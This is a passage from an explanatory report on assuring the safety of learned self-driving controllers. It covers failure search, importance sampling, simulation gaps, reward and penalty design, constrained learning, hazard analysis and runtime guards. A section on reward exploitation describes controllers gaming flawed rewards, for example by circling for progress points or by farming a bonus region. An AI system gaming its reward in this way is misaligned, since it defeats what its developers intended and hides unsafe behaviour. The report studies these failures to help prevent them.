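Real searches may vary hundreds of parameters. Some use genetic algorithms, which recombine the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at every moment of the run. The reward is higher for likely disturbances, and a run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from failure. This steers the search towards failures that could plausibly happen.

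*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand runs with random errors produced no collisions. After training, the search caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. A second method, which trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to produce dangerous errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

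Both methods chose errors that tend to cause collisions, so neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is a crash rate. Warner and colleagues also assumed their error model instead of measuring a real sensor's errors. They treat the model as the worst case for a sensor that meets its specification, and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. This is plausible for the size of the errors, but a real sensor may err in the same direction for many frames in a row, which is extremely unlikely in a model that draws every error separately.

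A search that finds no failures doesn't support a claim about the failure rate either. The 3/p rule requires tests drawn at random from the operational profile, and an optimiser departs from that profile by design. Ten thousand runs might all be variations of one near miss with a late report, while the car fails in low sun, which the search never tried. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. They also often scale poorly to scenes with many interacting vehicles, according to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026). Finding no failures is mildly reassuring if the method has found them in similar systems, but nobody can quantify that reassurance.

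Much of the research is about finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a carmaker which testing problems mattered most, then looked for relevant studies. One of the problems tied for first place was how to argue that testing is complete for systems in which one network does most of the driving. Of the 17 studies selected, one addressed that problem and 16 were about generating critical scenarios.

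### How many runs an estimate needs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is plain Monte Carlo simulation, in which testers sample scenarios at the rate they occur in real use and count the failures. If the car fails with probability p, N runs produce about Np failures, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np) of the true rate. A 10% standard error therefore takes 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if the car fails once in a million. Under the 3/p rule, testers need only 3 million failure-free runs, but those runs show only that the rate is below one in a million and don't measure it.

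Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs took 26 hours on a machine that costs $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine or 55 days on a thousand, and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford this for one scenario and one version of the software, but probably not for hundreds of scenarios every month. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the cost would be $1.6 billion.

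Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenarios common in the tests and correcting for this afterwards. If scenario x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the tests, each failure in that scenario counts with the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by N.

Suppose the car fails to detect the bus when, and only when, there is fog and a parked lorry hides part of the bus, and each of these conditions occurs independently in one approach in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million. Testers include fog in half of their runs and, independently, the lorry in half, so a quarter of the runs have both. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.25, or 4 in a million. In 300 runs about 75 fail, and the estimate is 75 × 0.000004/300, which is one in a million. The standard error is 10%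 of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match it.

Suppose the car also misses every bus in low sun, which occurs in one approach in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The testers didn't know about low sun and left it at its natural frequency, so a study of 300 runs has only a 0.3% chance of including it. Nearly every such study would still report a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10%. The method is unbiased in the mathematical sense, because the average over all possible studies is correct. But that average is correct only because of the rare studies that include low sun, some of which would report that the car misses about one bus in 75.

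Even that average is wrong if the tests leave out low sun. Importance sampling requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen, and testers can't check this for failures they haven't thought of. Plain sampling, given enough runs, would include every kind of failure in proportion to its frequency.

### Speed-ups in driving experiments

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a car among five others on about 2 kilometres of a Californian highway. They trained models of the other drivers to imitate people in traffic recordings. To find a good sampling distribution Q, they repeatedly ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, and shifted Q towards scenarios like those. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

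The gain in precision was sometimes small. For the rarest events, plain sampling with 1.3 million runs gave a rate of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. Importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave a rate of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9, compared with a standard error of 14.1 for the same number of plain runs. But the search for Q had used another 500,000 runs, and plain sampling with all 600,000 would have been more precise. The method did better on a second controller, which steers by camera images. The search took only 20,000 runs, and the standard error from the 50,000 runs that followed was less than half that of plain sampling.

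In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved much larger gains. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at well-chosen moments. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained only on those when a crash could soon happen.

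On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 metres in normal traffic, but about once in 300 runs among the trained vehicles. The researchers needed an average of 91,000 runs to measure the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, while plain sampling needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests, about 100,000 times as many.

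The estimates are unbiased only relative to the simulated normal traffic, which the researchers built from recordings. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, crashes caused by cutting in get half the weight they should, and the standard error does not reflect this. The experiments varied the traffic and the road layout but not conditions such as weather. Feng and colleagues also got misleading results from a poor Q when one version of their training method produced more crashes than before, but the weighted results underestimated the true rate.

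### Learned world models as simulators

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand. Many now train a world model, a network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given what the machine does. Waymo (2026) described one adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching camera images and laser measurements, and it can alter a recorded drive or generate a new scene, such as a street with an elephant on it. By then, Waymo's software had driven billions of miles in simulation. The announcement showed many realistic scenes but no comparison of simulated outcomes with real ones.

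Google DeepMind did make such a comparison for robot arms in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Its researchers adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the robot moved, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of the controller accurately but underestimated their success rates. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video, and the runs lasted only eight seconds.

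The same simulator was good at finding failures. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt the scene with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

Driving recordings contain few accidents because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before anyone is hurt. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), world models trained on such recordings fail systematically in safety-critical situations, which are the ones testers care about most. The paper's remedy is to add videos of real accidents to the training data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends testing narrow claims about a model instead of giving the whole model one safety score. For example, testers could check whether its forecasts of pedestrian positions are reliable for three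 seconds on new city routes.

### What the simulator has to get right

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two ways this gap misleads testers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides failures and creates false confidence. Other simulation errors create false alarms, so engineers waste time on faults the real car doesn't have.

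The features a simulator must reproduce accurately depend on the component being tested. A simulator for the planner needs correct distances, speeds and braking, which engineers can measure on a track. One for the vision component must also reproduce how flashing lights look through a wet windscreen at dusk. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also judged simulators by their purpose, and named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

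Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart both in a virtual street and on rollers in a laboratory. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart often failed to detect a vehicle ahead, after a single braking command it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely, and its laser scanner missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The laboratory tests were also imperfect. The vehicle ahead was a picture of a car printed on a panel, and the network often mistook the panel for a bed, probably because of the white space around the car. The virtual tests weren't repeatable, because the timing varied from run to run.

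Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same situations in both. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. The testers also run the real robot in 100 of these situations, and it succeeds in 80 of them, while the simulated robot succeeds in 88. The simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points in these 100 situations, so the testers lower their overall estimate from 90% to 82%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate valid confidence intervals for such corrected estimates. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, though the paper also includes a case in which the gap was too large for simulation to help.

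The savings are larger when simulated and real results correlate closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) combined 138 pairs of real and simulated driving scenes at intersections with additional simulated scenes, and its estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes alone. But it measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which has a value in every scene. If a car fails once in 1,000 scenes, 138 pairs will most likely contain no real failure, so testers can't tell whether the simulated car fails in the same scenes as the real one.

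### The smallest rate a simulator can support

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) states that the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus α, where α is an upper limit on the gap between simulation and reality. If the simulator shows one failure in a million runs and α is one in 1,000, the testers can claim only that the real failure probability is at most slightly more than one in 1,000. More simulated runs cannot bring that limit below α.

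Testers need real tests to make α smaller. The gap can be defined as the share of situations in which the real car fails but the simulated one doesn't. By the 3/p rule, showing that this share is below one in a million takes 3 million real tests without such a case, as many as they would need with no simulator.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do not assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against μ being the true rate. After each real test, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ), where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so the testers rule out every μ for which the money reaches that amount. Simulators help to choose the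 stakes, but only real results count as evidence. A bad simulator therefore makes the range of remaining rates wider but not invalid. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the ranges were on average about half as wide as those from other methods.

For rare failures, however, even perfect bets cannot reduce the number of real tests below what the 3/p rule requires. As long as no real test fails, the largest permitted stake multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) each time. Reaching 20 dollars takes n tests, where (1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the equation behind the 3/p rule. A claim of at most one missed bus in 1,000 still requires 3,000 failure-free real approaches. To use fewer, the testers must also treat simulated results as evidence, and they need grounds for trusting the simulator.

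Failure search requires much less of a simulator. If a search finds that the car drives past a bus when a lorry hides the bus's lights, testers can stage that situation on a closed track with a dummy bus. A false alarm takes up an afternoon. A confirmed failure is a specific hazard that engineers can work on, however often it occurs.

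## Turning an identified hazard into something a controller can learn

Waymo has had to recall its software because its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Engineers have a well-established routine for preventing a known hazard like this in a hand-written planner, but for a learned one they have to express the hazard as training examples, a penalty or a limit, and none of these captures everything they mean.

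### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. A delivery company could keep its cars off school routes while the buses are running. A taxi service can't do that, so its engineers make the hazard less likely by programming the planner's bus rule. They can trace that rule back to the hazard and forward to the tests that check it.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that designers usually partition a system, separating the parts that handle hazards from the parts that do its ordinary work. The bus rule could sit in a small module that new features for parking or changing lanes cannot alter, so only that module would need the highest level of assurance. A planner made of a single network can't be partitioned, because the weights that determine how it treats buses also determine how it changes lanes.

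### What a camera image leaves out

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the difference between intended and specified behaviour a "semantic gap". Even the hand-written rule has one, because it lets the car move off when the lights stop flashing, although a slow child may still be crossing. A human driver would wait, knowing what the rule is for. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, attribute semantic gaps to unpredictable surroundings, to unpredictable systems, and to handing machines decisions that people make by intuition or ethical judgement. They point out that current certification requires correct and complete specifications before a system goes into operation.

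Perception adds another gap. *Three Reasons Why* (Fang and Johnson, 2019) compares two kinds of industrial vehicle. The older kind follows a fixed path and uses simple devices such as proximity sensors. A proximity sensor's output corresponds directly to the presence of an object, within a measurement error that engineers can bound. They can therefore turn "do not hit anything" into a requirement on the sensor and test the sensor against it.

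The newer kind moves freely among people and has to recognise them, but no sensor measures whether something is a person. A trained network has to work that out from camera images, and engineers can't break "recognise people" down into requirements for its individual weights. The same applies to recognising a school bus with its lights flashing.

### Teaching the hazard by example

When a vision network fails to detect a bus, the obvious response is to collect more pictures of buses, label them and retrain the network. Under the National Academies' proposal, developers would first specify how many pictures they need and how varied they must be. The pictures might have to vary in distance, weather, time of day, and how much of the bus a parked lorry hides.

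Developers estimate how much training data they need by plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as they add data. Suppose the network misses 4% of buses after training on 10,000 images and 2% after training on 100,000. If each further halving also takes ten times as much data, reaching 0.1% would take about 2 billion images. The curve applies only to images like the ones used to measure it, so if none of them shows a bus in snow, developers can't use it to predict how often the network will miss buses in snow.

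Training also usually minimises the average error over all the images. Suppose 50 of 500,000 training images show a stopped bus with flashing lights. A network that misses all 50 can still label 99.99% of the images correctly. If a change to the weights corrects the labels of 100 ordinary images but makes the network miss the 50 buses, the average error falls, so training favours the change. The National Academies warn that error rates rise when rare cases become more common. A car trained mainly on recordings from July, for example, would meet far more school buses in September.

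They conclude that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They want developers to redesign the components so that their accuracy stays at a verified level throughout the operational design domain.

One remedy they suggest is cost-sensitive learning, which counts some errors more heavily than others. If each bus image counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the 50 buses make up about 9% of the total weight instead of 0.01%, so errors on them affect training much more. But the weighting adds no new buses, and the network may memorise the 50 it has. It also magnifies labelling mistakes, since one wrongly labelled bus has the influence of 1,000 ordinary images.

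### How large a penalty would have to be

In reinforcement learning, developers can reduce the planner's reward when it does something dangerous, but they have to decide by how much. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neither of the two main safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, defines safety in a way that developers could use in a reward.

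Suppose the penalty is 1 point for waiting behind the bus and 1,000 for a collision. If driving on leads to a collision with probability p, its expected penalty is 1,000p, so the best policy is to drive on whenever p is below one in 1,000. A car that made this choice ten times a day at just under that risk would hit someone about every 100 days. Better training would not help, because this behaviour scores best.

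A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but creates another problem, since the planner learns about collisions by having them.

| Collision penalty | Planner drives on if the risk is below | Collisions expected in a million training episodes at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

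With a collision risk of one in 10 million per episode, a penalty of 10 million points correctly averages one point per episode. But there is a 90% chance that a million episodes contain no collision. Driving on then appears to carry no penalty and saves a point each time, so training encourages it. If one collision does occur, the average penalty over the million episodes is 10 points, ten times the true value. Measuring the average penalty to within about 10% takes around 100 collisions, or a billion episodes.

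Developers can avoid this problem for a hazard they have already identified. In a simulator, they can make the collision 1,000 times as likely and divide the penalty by 1,000. The expected penalty is still 1 point, but a million episodes now contain about 100 collisions. This is importance sampling applied to training, and it requires knowing how often the event occurs on real roads. If the developers underestimate that frequency by a factor of ten, the planner will accept ten times the risk they intended.

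Developers can also penalise driving past the bus, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The simulator records whether the bus's lights are flashing, so it can apply this penalty without interpreting an image. An untrained planner will pass many buses and quickly receive many penalties. But developers then need a separate penalty for each such rule, and the planner will still depend on the vision component when it drives on a real road.

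### Penalties in published research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how the rewards in published research balanced progress against crashes. They compared each reward's scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

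For the other two, they worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally well. If a successful trip scores 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −1,000, the break-even point is about 1,000 successful trips per crash. For 10-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 10,000 kilometres, about 40 times the rate for human drivers in the IIHS comparison. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. These were research projects, one of which involved a racing game, but developers could not have relied on any of these rewards to make a car safe enough for the road.

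Keeping penalties small has a practical benefit early in training, when the planner drives badly. A realistic penalty at that stage can teach it, correctly, that it should not drive at all, so it stays still and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a planner avoids collisions by driving very slowly.

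Recent research still uses small penalties. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), simulated drivers earn 1 point for reaching their goal. In a collision, they lose a random amount between 0 and 3 points, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres a second. At 10 metres a second, they lose at most 4 points. If a collision also ends the trip and no other terms matter, driving scores better on average than staying parked for any crash risk below 20%. A planner trained this way may still drive very safely, because a trip without a crash scores highest. But the reward doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable when the planner has to choose between risk and delay.

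### When the planner exploits the reward

A reward measures something that usually accompanies good driving, so training may produce a controller that scores higher without driving well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, where bad behaviour scores well under the rules, from loopholes in the training environment, such as a bug in the simulator. The two overlap because the reward and the environment together define the task.

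Knox and colleagues illustrate a common loophole, in which a controller travels in circles and repeatedly collects points for progress without reaching the goal. They found nothing so blatant in the driving papers they reviewed, perhaps because developers had adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. All eight teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error. One paper did report a subtler problem. A simulated racing car earned points for staying near the centre of the track, so it stayed there even when another line would have been faster.

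*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar process of correction. The researchers first rewarded a simulated car for every second it was moving. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too timidly, so they rewarded high speed instead. They also found that the car kept switching between two safe lanes unless they rewarded it for staying in the right-hand lane.

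Developers can sometimes spot a loophole before training starts. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard driving score that checks a planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds. A planner could earn full marks with an implausible path between those times, so training used a version that checks every second from 1 to 5.

Some loopholes are too rare for trial and error to reveal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm earned points for reaching a target and a 50-point bonus for keeping its tip inside a small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements would hardly ever earn the bonus, but when the target happened to fall inside that region in one of the episodes, a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it. Rare rewards and rare penalties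 affect training differently because an arm that has found a bonus can return and collect it repeatedly, while a planner that makes a dangerous move without consequence usually receives no sign that the move was dangerous.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. A reward that worked for one planner may therefore fail for a better-trained successor. Pan and colleagues also sorted flawed rewards into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as errors of weighting, concept and scope. For the school bus, these could be a penalty that is too small, one for touching a child instead of for passing the bus, and one that applies only to buses in the car's own lane.

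Conventional software tests are unlikely to find any of these errors. Fang and Johnson note that reward exploitation has nothing to do with how the software is coded, so a component can pass the tests in existing standards and still behave unsafely.

Simpler rewards may leave fewer loopholes for a controller to exploit. *CaRL* (2025) argues that the usual sums of many terms need careful tuning and lead to undesirable shortcuts. Its planner earns points only for completing the route. A collision ends the episode, and the planner earns fewer points while it is committing a lesser offence such as speeding. It scored higher than earlier learned planners on two driving benchmarks. But if the only penalty for a collision is losing the rest of the route, a crash just before the destination brings almost no penalty.

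### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from the reward. Developers define a cost, such as 1 for every stopped bus the car passes, and set a limit d on J_c(π), the expected cost of a run under policy π. The training algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward J(π) that satisfies J_c(π) ≤ d.

The most common way to do this uses the Lagrangian

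L = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty, but the algorithm sets its value, not the developers. After each round of training, the algorithm adds α(J_c − d) to λ, where α is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the limit is 0.01 passed buses per trip and α is 100. If the planner passes 0.05 buses per trip, λ rises by 4. If the planner later passes only 0.005, λ falls by 0.5. The developers can therefore state a limit that a regulator would understand, instead of deciding how many minutes of delay a passed bus is worth.

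However, the limit applies to the average over many runs. If the limit is 25, a controller with no cost in nine runs and a cost of 240 in the tenth meets it, because its average is 24. Many methods also discount later costs, multiplying a cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, passing a bus one minute into the trip counts only 0.24% as much as passing one at the start.

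Setting the limit to zero does not guarantee that the controller will meet it. Because the measured cost can't be negative, λ can then never fall, and the planner may end up not moving at all. Rare events also remain a problem because the algorithm estimates J_c from sampled runs. If a million runs contain no collision, the estimate is zero, even if the true rate is one in 10 million.

### How often trained controllers break the limit

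In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared constrained methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a two-legged robot has to move forward under a low ceiling. They trained each controller for 500 million steps and called it safe if its average cost over 128 runs was below 25. The table shows six of the eight methods they tried.

| Method | Share of tasks with average cost within the limit | Times it had the highest reward while safe (out of 24) |
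|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Standard Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| Penalty that rises after violations (P3O) | 71% | 8 |
| Restricted changes to the policy (FOCOPS) | 83% | 6 |
| Remaining safety budget as an extra input (Sauté) | 25% | 1 |

The Lagrangian method clearly improves on a fixed penalty, though it usually gave up more reward than the best alternatives. The Sauté method is meant to keep almost every run within the limit, rather than just the average, but in this comparison it often exceeded the limit even on average.

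Controllers may also break the limit many times before they learn to stay within it. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on a task where a humanoid robot had to keep below a speed limit. Three of them exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. In some tasks the controller has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Such violations do no harm in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a street with real children.

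In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a standard Lagrangian method exceeded the cost limit during 68% of training on one robot task and 81% on another. The paper attributes this to the way λ adds up past violations. As a result, λ responds late, keeps rising until the cost is back below the limit, and then falls, so the cost oscillates. The paper's improved update rule reduced the two figures to 42% and 47%.

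The same paper shows that a trained controller can keep its average cost within the limit and still commit frequent violations. Four controllers for a simulated swimming robot had average costs between about 17 and 22, below the usual benchmark limit of 25, but violation rates between 12% and 38%. For some methods, results during training are also a poor guide to results afterwards. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found such gaps in several algorithms and suggests that some arise because the algorithm learns partly from data collected by older versions of the controller.

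In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian method broke a hard limit on a simulated quadcopter up to 35% of the time, while a mechanism that overrode unsafe commands during operation prevented every violation.

Camera images make this harder. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the controllers small colour images instead of direct measurements, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a safety limit. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward and still did not reliably stay within the limit. A car's designers can avoid part of this difficulty by giving the planner a list of objects from the vision component, but the constraint then works only if the list is right.

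### What hazard analysis can find

Training can address a hazard only after somebody has identified it. HAZOP's prompts about late, wrong or absent outputs remain useful for a learned component, because analysts can apply them without knowing how the network works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may also need new prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". A useful prompt for the car's vision component might be "changes from one image to the next".

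Hazard analysis is harder when analysts have to work out how a component might fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that traditional methods have worked best where failures come from broken parts and most of the behaviour is deterministic. In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the commands a controller gives and identify when each could be dangerous.

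| How a command can be unsafe | Example with the school bus |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The car doesn't brake for a stopped bus |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The car brakes hard on a fast road because of a bus in a car park |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts braking 20 metres from the bus |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car moves off while the lights are still flashing |

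Analysts can fill in this table for a hand-written planner or a network, since it describes only what the car does. STPA can also reveal accidents in which every component works as intended but the combination is dangerous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents had they been found earlier. The method takes a lot of expert labour, though, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it is used mainly in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake.

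In the next step of STPA, engineers ask why an unsafe command might occur. For brakes, they can list worn pads, leaking fluid and overheating. For the vision network, they can write "does not recognise the bus", but they have no list of the conditions that cause this. The bus might be an unusual colour, or the network might have learned to rely on something in the background.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace this step with experiments. They divide a mission into phases, disturb the controller in each one, and look for conditions associated with failures. They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree.

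| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres a second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres a second | 95% |
| 9 metres a second | 55% |
| 18 metres a second | 40% |

Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres. A simple count of successes would not have shown this. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres a second, as long as conditions matched its training. That seems too generous. If the 95% success rate means 19 successes in 20 runs, as the size of their other tests suggests, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level.

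To correct the problems, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in each level of wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet published the results. These corrections are again examples and penalties, with the same limitations as before. They also acknowledge that their experiments may miss rare cases. The experiments will not reveal a cause that nobody thinks to include among the disturbances, such as an unusually painted bus.

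### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that written rules have the same weakness. A hand-written planner has rules only for situations its programmers foresaw, whereas a penalty for collisions applies to any collision, whether with a mattress falling off a lorry or a child running into the road. Knox and colleagues cite standard textbooks that recommend rewarding the outcome you want instead of prescribing how to achieve it. A planner trained on human driving may also learn precautions that no engineer would think to write down, such as slowing down when a ball rolls into the street.

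Training can even produce hazards that no engineer scripted. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), many simulated cars learn to drive among one another. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and becomes an obstacle, so the other cars get practice with blocked roads. Waymo's low crash rate also suggests that software with many learned components can handle a wide variety of situations, although the crash rate alone doesn't show which components are responsible.

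This is a good argument for using learned controllers, but it does not show that they avoid any particular hazard. Training can teach a planner to avoid only the harms that affect its score or appear in its examples. Knox and colleagues note that an outcome left out of the reward has no effect on it. Most cars that pass a stopped school bus don't hit anyone, so training a planner only to avoid collisions does little to teach it to stop. Such a planner could crash far less often than human drivers and still pass every stopped school bus it meets.

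## Putting an engineered guard around the learned controller

When nobody can show that a learned planner will avoid a hazard, engineers can put a simpler mechanism, called a runtime guard, between the planner and the brakes. The guard checks each command against a limit the engineers have specified and overrides any command that would violate it.

Some fighter pilots already fly with such a guard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call collisions with the ground the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because hard turns can make pilots faint or lose their bearings. The guard automatically predicts the aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is going to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers didn't have to prove anything about the pilot, and the same idea lets engineers build a guard around a neural network without proving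 anything about the network.

### Monitor, switch and backup controller

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and update controllers while the machines were running. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state, and a switch gives control to a simple backup controller shortly before recovery would become impossible.

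*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the assumptions behind a short safety proof for a guard that checks every proposed action. It assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe, that the backup's actions never take it out of such states, and that the check never approves an action that would. The machine therefore always stays recoverable, whatever the network proposes. Engineers have to analyse the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the network. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for this reason, as complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

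Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each machine. Suppose a guard must keep a car from hitting anything in its lane. The car is travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour), can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to respond. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 ≈ 37 metres.

The guard must therefore start full braking when the obstacle is about 37 metres away. If one of the guard's assumptions is wrong, the car hits the obstacle at the speed shown in the last column.

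| What is different in reality | Distance at which the guard should have acted | Speed at impact if it acts at 37 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 metres | none |
| The obstacle is 2 metres closer than measured | 39 metres, as measured | 5 metres a second |
| The delay is 0.5 seconds | 43 metres | 8 metres a second |
| A wet road allows 4 metres per second squared | 54 metres | 12 metres a second |
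| Ice allows 1 metre per second squared | 204 metres | 18 metres a second |

Engineers can add a 2-metre margin for the sensor error with little drawback. Grip is a bigger problem because it greatly affects stopping distance and is hard to measure before the car brakes. A guard set for wet roads brakes 17 metres too early on dry ones, and a guard set for ice would brake for almost everything in city traffic.

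### Computing the limit from a model

The braking guard needs only one formula. If a machine can be in many states and chance affects what happens next, a computer can work out the limits from a model instead. The result is a shield, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed for learned controllers. The shield corrects an action only if the action would violate the specification.

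In a simple example, a car moves towards a bus in steps. The action "drive" takes it one step closer. "Brake" stops it with probability 0.9; otherwise the car slides one step closer and can brake again. From one step away, braking leads to a collision with probability 0.1. From two steps away, the car would have to slide twice to collide, so the risk of braking is 0.01. Driving on from there would take it to one step away, where the risk is 0.1 even if it brakes. If the engineers accept a risk of at most 0.02, the shield blocks "drive" at two steps. It allows "drive" at three steps because the car can still brake at two, where the risk is 0.01.

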